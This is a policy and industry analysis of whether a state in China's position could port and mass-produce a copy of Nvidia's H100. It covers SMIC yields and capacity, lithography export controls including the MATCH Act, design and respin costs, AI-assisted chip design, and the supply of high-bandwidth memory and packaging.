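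In a 2026 analysis, the research group Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone processors work. That implies 0.26 defects per cm² and a yield of only 12% for an 800 mm² die. The table applies the three defect rates to different dies and doesn't count defective dies that spare cores make usable.

| Die | 0.07 per cm² (TSMC, 2023) | 0.14 per cm² (SMIC, 2023 rumour) | 0.26 per cm² (Epoch AI's assumption) |
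|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor, 137 mm² | 91% | 83% | 70% |
| Ascend 950 die, about 400 mm² | 76% | 57% | 35% |
| Half of an H100 ported to N+3, about 500 mm² | 70% | 50% | 27% |
| Ascend 910C die, about 665 mm² | 63% | 39% | 18% |
| Largest printable die, 858 mm² | 55% | 30% | 11% |

The two SemiAnalysis reports may not conflict as much as they seem to, since a process with 0.14 defects per cm² would have a high yield on phone chips and a low one on the larger Ascend 910C. For the same reason, yield figures are hard to use without a die size. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* relays a press forecast of about 30% yield on SMIC's 5nm-class process. That would mean 0.88 defects per cm² for a phone chip like the Kirin 9020, but 0.18 for a die the size of the 910C's.

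Huawei's design choices are probably better evidence of SMIC's yield than any of these numbers. Each Ascend chip contains two processor dies, and Huawei shrank each die from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Huawei is short of computing power, so it would probably not give up 40% of the silicon in each chip if SMIC could make large dies well.

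### How many wafers SMIC can process

Estimates of SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, whose sources said in February 2026 that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

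Some of the gap may arise because Nikkei's figure is for output, and a new production line can take many months to reach full capacity. Both figures are small compared with SMIC's total, which TrendForce puts at the equivalent of 1.06 million 8-inch wafers a month, or about 470,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. SMIC was expected to add about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2026 across all its processes. For the higher estimate to be right, 15,000 of those would have to be for 7nm and below, which seems possible.

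SMIC has little capacity to spare. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and it was raising wafer prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Liang and Li consider SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability (2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). A second Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun 7nm production, but heise online expects its output at the end of 2026 to be enough mainly for small production runs.

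### From wafers to accelerators

Suppose a state in China's position gave a quarter of its advanced wafers to a cut-down H100 on N+3, with a single die of 858 mm². About 60 such dies fit on a wafer. At the defect rate implied by Epoch AI's figures, and with spare blocks covering half the die, 33% of the dies would be usable. At the rate Epoch AI uses for Ascend chips, 80% of those would survive packaging.

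| | Higher capacity estimate | Lower capacity estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Wafers a year for the copy | 180,000 | 60,000 |
| Dies printed | 10.8 million | 3.6 million |
| Usable dies | 3.5 million | 1.2 million |
| Finished accelerators a year | 2.8 million | 0.9 million |

If each copy had 76% of an H100's peak speed, the year's production would equal 2.2 million or 0.7 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Production depends heavily on yield. It would fall by two-thirds without usable spare blocks and rise by two-thirds at SMIC's rumoured rate of 0.14 defects per cm².

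Even the lower figure would fill many large clusters, so poor yield would make each copy expensive but wouldn't by itself stop a state from copying the chip. The copies would also need far more high-bandwidth memory than China makes. Both Epoch AI and Patel et al. consider memory a tighter limit on Huawei's 2026 production than SMIC's wafers.

SMIC can't use the wafers it spends on copies for other chips. Huawei's recent phone processors need the same N+3 process as its Ascend 950 accelerators. A wafer holds about 460 dies the size of the Kirin 9020, and about 320 of them would work at the assumed defect rate. The same wafer would yield 20 usable accelerator dies. Ten million phone processors would therefore take about 31,000 wafers, enough for half a million copied accelerators. Huawei's newest phones probably use more silicon each, because the Kirin 9050 Pro has two stacked dies.

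Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave only a small share of its capacity to Ascend dies because phone chips made better business sense. But a government could order SMIC to make more Ascend dies instead. TSMC can still make processors for other Chinese phone makers, so the country would not run out of phones if Huawei made fewer.

### What limits expansion

The number of lithography machines sets an upper limit on the number of wafers. In 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie expected SMIC's first 7nm fab to have 15 of ASML's immersion scanners, which are DUV machines that print finer features by keeping water between the lens and the wafer. They assumed that each scanner could expose 165 wafers an hour and that each wafer needed 60 exposures. Running day and night for 30 days, the fab could then process

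15 × 165 × 24 × 30 / 60 ≈ 30,000 wafers a month.

Multi-patterning reduces this capacity because each wafer needs more exposures. If a denser process needed 80 exposures per wafer, the same 15 scanners could handle only about 22,000 wafers. Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimated that making a 5nm-class chip without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60% and the total cost of processing a wafer by about 20%, not counting any yield loss.

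SMIC has been able to add scanners because export controls have not covered all of them. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 series to China, and even to some SMIC sites, although those machines can make 7nm-class chips. Most other equipment for 7nm also works for 28nm, so a factory can order it for the older process and use it for the newer one. Chinese firms have also stockpiled tools in the months after the United States announced controls and before Japan and the Netherlands adopted matching ones, which they sometimes never did.

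Scanners also need maintenance and spare parts. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, argues that DUV machines need constant servicing from the engineers who build them, and that ending that servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. This may be too confident, because Chinese engineers have worked with these machines for years and could probably keep some running with parts taken from others, though with more downtime and worse alignment.

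Chinese toolmakers can't yet replace ASML. According to heise online, China's lithography machines are suitable for processes down to 28nm. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei has set up a tool company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment, and has bought more than $9 billion of tools to use in its own fabs and to reverse-engineer.

They also believe that Huawei owns and runs several fabs under other names, and cite reporting that these fabs could together make more than SMIC by 2026. Their estimates of SMIC's capacity don't include these fabs. The ownership claim is partly inference, and it is unclear how many advanced wafers the fabs have produced.

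China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, though a follower that knows the method works should need less time. Epoch AI expects that Chinese machines probably won't be ready until after 2030, and that SMIC won't be able to get beyond 5nm-class density before then.

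### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress would stop China from buying more immersion scanners. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would ban sales of the most important chipmaking tools to all of China, not just to particular factories, which would make it much harder to order a scanner for one fab and move it to another. According to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, the ban would cover at least DUV immersion lithography and cryogenic etching, which carves deep, narrow features at very low temperatures.

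The bill would also deny licences for supplying or servicing equipment at named companies' fabs, including those of SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the servicing clause as critical. A servicing ban could shrink the fabs' stock of working equipment, whereas a sales ban would only stop it from growing.

Most of these scanners come from the Netherlands, so the bill depends on allies. As introduced in April 2026, it would give them 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they refused, the US government would claim jurisdiction over their tools, for example because the tools contain American parts. China could use those months to stockpile scanners, a risk noted in the bill. The controls would expire after five years, possibly around the time a Chinese EUV machine became usable.

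The Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Lawmakers have since scaled back the bill, but the version described in Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. In July the bill was due to go into the Senate's defence bill alongside the Chip Security Act, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The MATCH Act is therefore probably the equipment bill in the package congressional leaders have since agreed on.

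## The cost of masks, tape-outs, respins and validation

Before a foundry could make copies in volume, the copyist would have to pay for a finished layout and a set of masks, and then test whether the chip worked. People often lump these expenses together as the cost of designing a chip, which is partly why estimates for a 7nm chip range from $50 million to $250 million.

### Four overlapping costs

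The mask set is the smallest of the four costs. In 2016 AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, put it at $2 million for a 28nm chip and $8 million to $10 million for a 7nm one, according to lecture slides by Baas. In 2022 SemiAnalysis put a 7nm set at more than $10 million in *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, and expected 3nm sets to approach $40 million. A SemiWiki forum member put a set for 4nm, an improved version of 5nm, at well over $10 million.

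A tape-out costs more than its masks because the company also pays for a first batch of wafers, packaging, testing and foundry fees. Tong, Cherney and Hu reported for Reuters in 2025 that a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a finished chip.

The design project covers all the engineering before tape-out, and often the chip's software too. Many published figures come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), whose 2022 estimates appear in ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*. A presentation by the chip company Marvell, reported in VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022), gave similar numbers. But several start-ups that SemiAnalysis had worked with spent only $50 million to $75 million on a 7nm chip, including software and tape-out.

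| | 7nm | 5nm class | 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask set | $8–10 million (AMD); over $10 million (SemiAnalysis) | Well over $10 million (SemiWiki forum) | Approaching $40 million (SemiAnalysis) |
| Tape-out | Tens of millions | Tens of millions | Tens of millions |
| Design project, IBS | $217 million | $416 million | $590 million |
| Design project, Marvell | $249 million | $449 million | $581 million |
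| Design project, start-ups | $50–75 million | No figure | No figure |

Validation rarely gets its own estimate because most of the cost is salaries and delay. Intel's Ice Lake server processor first powered on in December 2018 but did not go on sale until April 2021, after six revisions. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had gone through 12 versions by mid-2022 and still wasn't ready. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia has an extensive in-house system for simulation and testing and often needs less than a year.

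### Why design estimates differ

The IBS figures describe a large chip from a company that has to develop everything itself. Shilov notes in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that start-ups license as many blocks as they can, while established firms reuse their own. ETNews also describes the IBS figures as maximums. The research firm Semico put the average silicon design cost much lower, at $4.8 million in 2019, according to SemiWiki, but that average covers chips on every process, including old ones.

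Estimates of design cost also tend to fall as engineers gain experience with a process. IBS put a 5nm design at $542 million in 2018 and $416 million in 2022. *What Does Advanced-Process Chip Design Cost?* (Adrian, 2025) reports that the estimate for 14nm and 16nm chips fell from about $310 million to $106 million. It also argues that AI chips are relatively simple to design because they repeat the same arithmetic units many times. However, Nvidia's accelerators are more complex than most start-ups' chips, and Shilov notes that large companies can spend hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on a new platform.

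Software accounts for $314 million of IBS's $725 million estimate for a 2nm chip, or 43%. Anyone copying a chip who could run the original's software would avoid most of that cost. Subtracting the same share from the 5nm estimate leaves about $236 million.

### Extra masks without EUV

Multi-patterning takes more masks than printing each layer in one exposure. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask-technology company D2S, recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some chips needed more than 100 masks before EUV arrived. Fujimura expects companies without EUV to need triple or quadruple patterning at 7nm and below.

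The extra masks needed to replace EUV with DUV would add little to the cost. According to CSET, a 5nm wafer can have up to 14 EUV layers. A member of the SemiWiki forum said a DUV mask costs less than $150,000 and an EUV mask more than $300,000. If a foundry replaced each of 14 EUV masks with three DUV masks, it would need 28 more masks, but at those prices its mask bill would rise by at most $2.1 million, from $4.2 million to $6.3 million.

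The delay matters more. Fabs commonly take a day to a day and a half per mask layer, so 28 extra layers would add four to six weeks to every batch of wafers, including the prototypes.

### Full and metal-only respins

The cost of a respin depends on which layers have to change. A full respin changes the transistors as well as the wiring, so the company replaces most or all of the masks and the foundry starts again with blank wafers.

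A metal-only respin changes just the wiring. Designers prepare for this by scattering spare gates across the die, which they can connect later. The foundry can also set aside some wafers once the transistors are finished, then add the corrected wiring when the new masks arrive. This saves the weeks needed to make the transistors again.

Eternal Learning's *Metal ECO flow*, an engineering tutorial, puts a metal-only change at two to four masks, compared with around 100 for a full respin. The two-to-four estimate is probably too low for SMIC, where a single layer of fine wiring can take several masks. Two commenters on the SemiAnalysis newsletter disagreed about the savings. One argued that a correction leaves 99% of a mask unchanged and so avoids most of the engineering cost. The other replied that the lowest wiring layers need such fine masks that, at advanced nodes, the masks for a respin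 cost nearly as much as a new set.

Suppose a fix changed two layers of fine wiring, which need four masks each, and the connections between them, which need two more. At $150,000 per mask, those ten masks would cost $1.5 million, compared with $12 million for a full set of 80.

Each of Intel's revisions took a few months. According to a SemiWiki article promoting reprogrammable circuits, a full respin can delay a launch by six to twelve months, including redesign and revalidation. A metal-only respin might take about half as long as a full one.

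### How often the first chip works

In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey conducted with Wilson Research Group, only 5% of the 320 participants who worked on custom chips reported that their first silicon succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. The other 284 participants worked on FPGAs, which are reprogrammable.

The first-time silicon success rate had historically been around 30%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. But the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* cautions against comparing exact values across that change. Harry Foster, who runs the study, says in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* that the results don't establish a single cause for the decline. Some large chipmakers also plan for as many as four respins,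 so not every respin is unexpected.

SemiWiki reports that logic errors ranked first among the causes of respins in the 2022 edition, followed by analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. A port reuses logic that already works, so it should avoid many logic errors, although removing the governance logic could introduce new ones. But the copyist has to rebuild the analogue circuits, power grid and clock network for a new process, so the first chip could still fail in many ways.

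Verification before manufacture took an average of 49% of project time on custom chips in 2026, according to the Verification Academy, Siemens' training site. That figure understates its share of the labour. Siemens' *Part 8*, on the 2022 survey, reports about one verification engineer per designer, and sometimes five per designer on processors. Designers also spent 49% of their own time on verification. If the verification engineers did nothing else, verification took about 75% of the labour on an average project and more than 90% on a processor project with five verification engineers per designer. A copyist without the original test benches would have to redo much of this work.

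### A budget and calendar for a ported H100

Suppose a Chinese copyist has the H100's complete RTL and test benches, and ports a cut-down version to SMIC's N+3 process. It employs 600 engineers for 18 months before tape-out and keeps 300 afterwards. Each engineer costs $200,000 a year including overheads, which is probably high for China. The first chips need a full respin, and the second batch needs a metal-only respin.

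The budget assumes $100 million for software, computers, replacement blocks and analogue test chips. It also assumes $30 million for each full tape-out, $5 million for the metal-only tape-out and $20 million for laboratory equipment. The table adds salaries to the cost of each stage.

| Stage | Months | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Porting and verification | 18 | $280 million |
| First tape-out | 6 | $60 million |
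| Validation and corrections | 3 | $35 million |
| Full respin | 6 | $60 million |
| Validation and corrections | 2 | $10 million |
| Metal-only respin | 3 | $20 million |
| Final validation | 3 | $15 million |
| **Total** | **41** | **$480 million** |

Masks and prototypes account for only $65 million of this. If the copyist had only a recovered netlist and needed another 18 months to understand it and write test benches, the total cost would rise to about $660 million and the total time to about five years.

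At the yields assumed earlier for N+3, each wafer gives about 16 finished accelerators, so 100,000 copies would take about 6,250 wafers. CSET cites an estimate of $17,000 for a 5nm wafer from TSMC, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer* gives a price of over $20,000 for 3nm. At $20,000 each, SMIC's wafers would cost $125 million.

Each accelerator also needs 80 gigabytes of HBM, which costs $1,600 at an assumed $20 a gigabyte. One package in five fails during assembly and its memory is lost, so the state has to buy 125,000 sets for $200 million. If the memory cost twice as much, the total would be $400 million.

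Wafers and memory therefore cost $325 million, less than developing the copy. That is about $8,000 per accelerator before packaging, while an H100 has typically sold for $25,000 or more. The development cost would add $48,000 per chip if spread over 10,000 chips, but $480 if spread over a million.

The development budget is not much money for a state like China. It is about 1% of the 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) that China's third national semiconductor fund raised in 2024.

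The state would find it harder to shorten the schedule than to cover the expense. A project that began in December 2026 would be ready for volume production around May 2030, eight years after Nvidia announced the H100. Tong and colleagues report that OpenAI could pay for faster manufacturing, and the state could similarly give prototypes priority in the fab. Cutting the 15 months of mask-making, fabrication and packaging by a third would save five months. The state could also tape out two versions at once, one with more cautious analogue circuits, which would cost an extra $30 million but make a respin less likely. Hiring more engineers would help less, because they can't validate a chip until it comes back from the fab.

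### Access to design software and masks

The schedule also depends on the copyist having good design software. Three companies dominate this market: the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, which is based in the United States but German-owned. In late May 2025 the US government told them that they would need licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal. The interruption was too short to stop a project lasting several years, but it gave Chinese companies a strong reason to look for domestic tools. The reversal did not help Huawei, which remained on the US trade blacklist.

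China's largest supplier of chip-design tools, Empyrean, is strongest in analogue and display-panel design. The United States blacklisted it in December 2024. Other Chinese firms sell tools for simulation and for modelling transistors. The hardest tools to replace are those for synthesising, laying out and timing very large digital chips at advanced nodes. Huawei has managed with Chinese tools for its phone processors, but a ported H100 would have a die about six times as large. The copyist could also use old or pirated American tools, provided someone adapted SMIC's PDK to them.

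Masks look like less of a problem. SMIC has its own mask shop, so a copyist wouldn't have to send the layout abroad. The electron-beam machines that write advanced masks come mainly from Austria and Japan, and losing access to new machines or spare parts would slow production, but a prototype needs only one set of masks. A commenter on SemiAnalysis estimated that writing a leading-edge mask takes a day or two. At a day each, four machines could write 80 masks in 20 days. A Chinese mask shop, presumably SMIC's, has evidently already made complete sets for Huawei's N+3 phone processors.

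### What AI can speed up

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño, an accelerator it developed with the chip company Broadcom, had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, half the time allowed above for porting an existing design. The two companies believe this is the fastest development cycle ever for a high-performance custom chip. By the time of the announcement, samples were running AI models in the laboratory at the intended speed and power. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the design and optimisation, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the time saved was due to them. Broadcom also contributed its experience and networking technology, which a copyist in China would not have.

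All three big design-software companies now offer AI agents, which still depend on the older tools (Downing, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, 2026). If an agent rewrites a block or a test, for example, a conventional simulator still has to check the result. Synopsys planned to make its platform of seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026). Cadence lets customers run its models on their own computers and train them further on their own designs (Downing, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*, 2026). A firm that can't buy these products would need agents that work with Chinese tools.

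Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey used AI or machine learning in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across the process. These figures count older machine-learning methods as well as language models. The leading uses were finding the causes of bugs, writing tests and measuring how much of a design the tests cover. A copyist who stole a design without its test benches would need help with these tasks.

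The same survey found a success rate of 5% for first chips, so widespread use of AI has not yet made them reliable. The tools may still help, since chips are also becoming more complex and many teams have only just started using AI agents.

Faster hardware for testing designs may also help. Siemens (2026) reported that it and Nvidia had run trillions of clock cycles of unfinished designs on programmable chips within days. A 2 GHz accelerator runs a trillion cycles in only about eight minutes, but that is enough to run real software and catch errors before paying for masks.

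If AI halved the time for the H100 port from 18 months to nine, and cut the three rounds of validation from eight months to five, the project would take 29 months instead of 41 and cost about $105 million less in salaries. Making masks, wafers and packages would still take 15 months, about half of the shorter schedule. AI could save more time if better verification avoided the full respin, which takes six months on its own. The same tools would also help engineers designing an indigenous chip, and would probably save them more time because they have more design work.

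## Supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

Copies of the H100's processor die would be useless without HBM and packaging. None of the three companies that dominate HBM is Chinese. SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 李's *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (2026).

### How HBM works

An HBM stack contains dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each DRAM wafer, fills them with copper to make vertical connections, and grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. It then cuts out the dies and stacks eight or twelve of them, joining each to the next with tiny solder bumps. A base die at the bottom passes data between the memory dies and the processor.

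One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of eight layers has a 98% chance of working, 85% of the stacks will work. At 90% per layer, only 43% will.

The H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but its five HBM stacks supply only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it has to use each byte in about 590 operations to keep its arithmetic units busy. It can easily do this when it reads a long prompt, because it can apply each of the model's parameters to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) at once. But the model writes its reply one token at a time, and the H100 has to read the parameters from memory again for each token. On one H100, a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters can write at most 48 tokens a second for a single user (3,350 / 70). Halving the memory speed would halve that to 24, even with a faster processor.

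### Matching the processor to its memory

Each generation of HBM has its own interface. The speeds in the table are typical ones, and products vary.

| Generation | Data connections per stack | Channels | Gigabits per second per connection | Terabytes per second per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 8 | 3.6 | 0.46 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 16 | 6.4 | 0.82 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 16 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
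| HBM4 | 2,048 | 32 | 8 | 2.0 |

The processor's memory controllers, the analogue circuits at its edges and the wiring in the interposer all have to match the memory, so an H100 copy couldn't use HBM4 unless its makers redesigned all three. Each stack also needs enough capacity. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has four places for memory, and its 96-gigabyte version needs a 24-gigabyte stack in each. Epoch AI points out that Huawei's leftover HBM2E stacks don't suit it because they hold only 16 gigabytes and are too slow.

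The H100 is more flexible. Nvidia sold a slower version with HBM2E, which supplied 2 terabytes a second, so the design can evidently work with two generations of memory. Since a port needs new analogue circuits anyway, the copyist could adapt them to a different memory. But the copyist would have to choose the memory two or three years before production, without knowing which kinds it could get.

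### Export controls and the Korean stockpile

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM exports to China. They also cover HBM that foreign companies make with American technology (すまほん!!, *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計*, 2026), so they apply to SK Hynix and Samsung. They restrict HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack, which every type then in production exceeded.

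In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, the analyst Dylan Patel says that the US government signalled the ban for nine months before imposing it. Chinese buyers used the time to stockpile about 13 million stacks. The Decoder, citing research by Patel and colleagues, reports that 11.4 million of these came from Samsung and that the whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Huawei Ascend 910C accelerators.

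Most of the stockpile of high-bandwidth memory is gone. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, about 166 million gigabytes, and used about 122 million gigabytes in 2024 and 2025. The remainder would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects Huawei to use up the rest during 2026.

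The 910C is evidence of how much Huawei relied on foreign parts. TechInsights took one apart and found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung, according to a Bloomberg report that Notebookcheck cites.

### Smuggled memory

The controls ban exports of HBM on its own, but restrict packages that contain a processor according to the processor's performance. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes how smugglers exploit this gap, based on reporting by The Information. One smuggler runs a firm that designs processors too weak for data-centre use. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors and ship them to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and cars. Workshops there heat the packages to remove the memory, which cracks or warps many of the stacks, and throw the processors away.

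A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E unit now sells for about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The scale of the trade is much less certain because, as TechRadar pointed out, the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules.

At $4,000 a stack, the memory for one H100 copy would cost $20,000, compared with the $1,600 assumed in the earlier budget. The memory for 100,000 finished copies would cost $2.5 billion, about five times as much as developing the chip. A state might be willing to pay that for one cluster, but it could hardly rely on memory smuggled in suitcases to produce a million accelerators a year.

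### CXMT's progress

China's best hope for a domestic supply of HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest DRAM maker. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in late October 2026 that CXMT had already sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. The chips reported in August may therefore have been mostly samples.

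Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. The gap may be easier to close than it looks. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, CXMT would be stacking 82% to 86% of layers successfully and SK Hynix 96%. CXMT is going ahead despite poor yields because Chinese accelerator makers are short of memory.

In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. That would limit the performance of a copy of Nvidia's Blackwell, which uses HBM3E. CXMT's memory should be good enough for a copy of the H100, which uses HBM3 and runs it at only about 5.2 gigabits per second per connection.

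South Korean prosecutors attribute part of CXMT's progress to theft. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing DRAM technology to the company. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people over the leak of Samsung's 10nm-class DRAM process. They said one researcher copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before moving to CXMT, and that CXMT adapted the process to its own equipment and began mass production in 2023. They also said the stolen technology gave CXMT a basis for developing HBM.

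If the prosecutors are right, this theft was more successful than any of the chip-design cases described earlier. But the alleged theft mostly concerned how to make DRAM dies, and CXMT, which now makes enough of them to hold 10% of the world market by revenue, would still have had to learn how to stack them.

CXMT plans to grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's monthly wafer starts for HBM to rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, another Chinese company, makes a tenth as much. These forecasts could easily be too high for 2026. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

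### Huawei's own memory

Huawei says its Ascend 950 accelerators use two types of high-bandwidth memory that it developed itself. HiBL 1.0, the cheaper type, is for recommendation systems and processing prompts. HiZQ 2.0 is for training models and generating replies, and provides 144 gigabytes of capacity and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026). Huawei has not said who makes either type.

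Epoch AI thinks HiBL isn't HBM. A purported photograph of the 950PR, the version that uses HiBL, shows memory modules too far from the processor dies for an HBM connection. The memory looks more like LPDDR, a cheaper type that is common in phones and that CXMT makes in large quantities. HiBL gives the 950PR 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, half as much as the older 910C gets from HBM.

The origin of HiZQ is harder to work out. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT uses HBM from CXMT and XMC, plus some smuggled stacks. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Huawei may therefore have designed a memory system that no Chinese factory can make enough of.

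Huawei engineers are due to present a more ambitious design on 16 February at ISSCC 2027, a leading chip-design conference, according to its draft programme. The custom HBM has 4,096 data connections and 64 channels, both twice the HBM4 standard. The paper's title gives the number of connections but not the stack's area, so it cannot confirm the claim in TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) that the design has twice the "data-pin density" of current Korean HBM. Huawei has also not disclosed the speed of each connection, so outsiders cannot yet calculate the bandwidth.

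ISSCC accepts only papers with measurements from real silicon, as 李 notes, so Huawei has presumably made at least a few working stacks. Mass production could be difficult, because Huawei bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them up, so good dies end up bonded to bad ones. A conventional HBM maker can test the dies first and stack only the good ones. If 80% of the dies on each of Huawei's wafers worked, only 33% of its five-layer stacks would, unless spare memory cells made up for some of the faults.

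The stacks may also hold little memory. Each would hold 16 gigabytes if one layer contains the memory controllers and the other four are 4-gigabyte dies, the largest CXMT will present at the conference. Samsung will present a 48-gigabyte HBM4E stack there, with connections running at 17 gigabits a second. Over 2,048 connections, one Samsung stack would provide about 4.4 terabytes a second, slightly more bandwidth than all the memory in an Ascend 950DT.

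It is unclear whether the ISSCC design is related to HiZQ. Either way, the design would be a poor match for a copied chip because it puts the memory controllers in the stack, while the H100 has them on the processor die. The copyist would have to redesign that part of the processor.

### The September price rise

*China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese companies increasingly buy on the grey market for several times the price elsewhere. Other Chinese designers, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, also raised their prices.

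HBM probably doesn't fully explain the price increases. The 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, a larger percentage increase than for the 910C, which does use HBM. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR doesn't use HBM, something else must have raised its price, such as the cost of ordinary DRAM or strong demand for Chinese accelerators.

### Interposer packaging

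TSMC calls its main packaging method for AI accelerators CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. In the version it used for the H100, TSMC makes a wafer of silicon interposers, with fine copper wiring on top and vertical connections through the silicon. It attaches the processor dies and memory stacks to the wafer with tiny solder bumps and fills the gaps with resin. It then grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections, adds larger bumps, cuts out each assembly and mounts it on a substrate.

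The wiring in interposers is coarse compared with a processor's, so a foundry can make them with old equipment and without EUV. Assembly is harder. Silicon and substrate expand by different amounts when heated, which can bend the package and break connections. Every part also has to survive assembly. If attaching each part succeeded 97% of the time, 83% of packages with one processor die and five memory stacks would work, as would 74% of packages with two processor dies and eight stacks, such as Blackwell.

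Packaging is one of the Chinese chip industry's strengths. For decades, foreign companies have sent chips to China for assembly, which gave firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian experience and scale. SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and JCET co-founded, specialises in silicon interposers. There are few public figures for these companies' output and yield on large AI packages, but Ascend production gives a rough minimum for output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Chinese firms presumably packaged nearly all of them. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80%.

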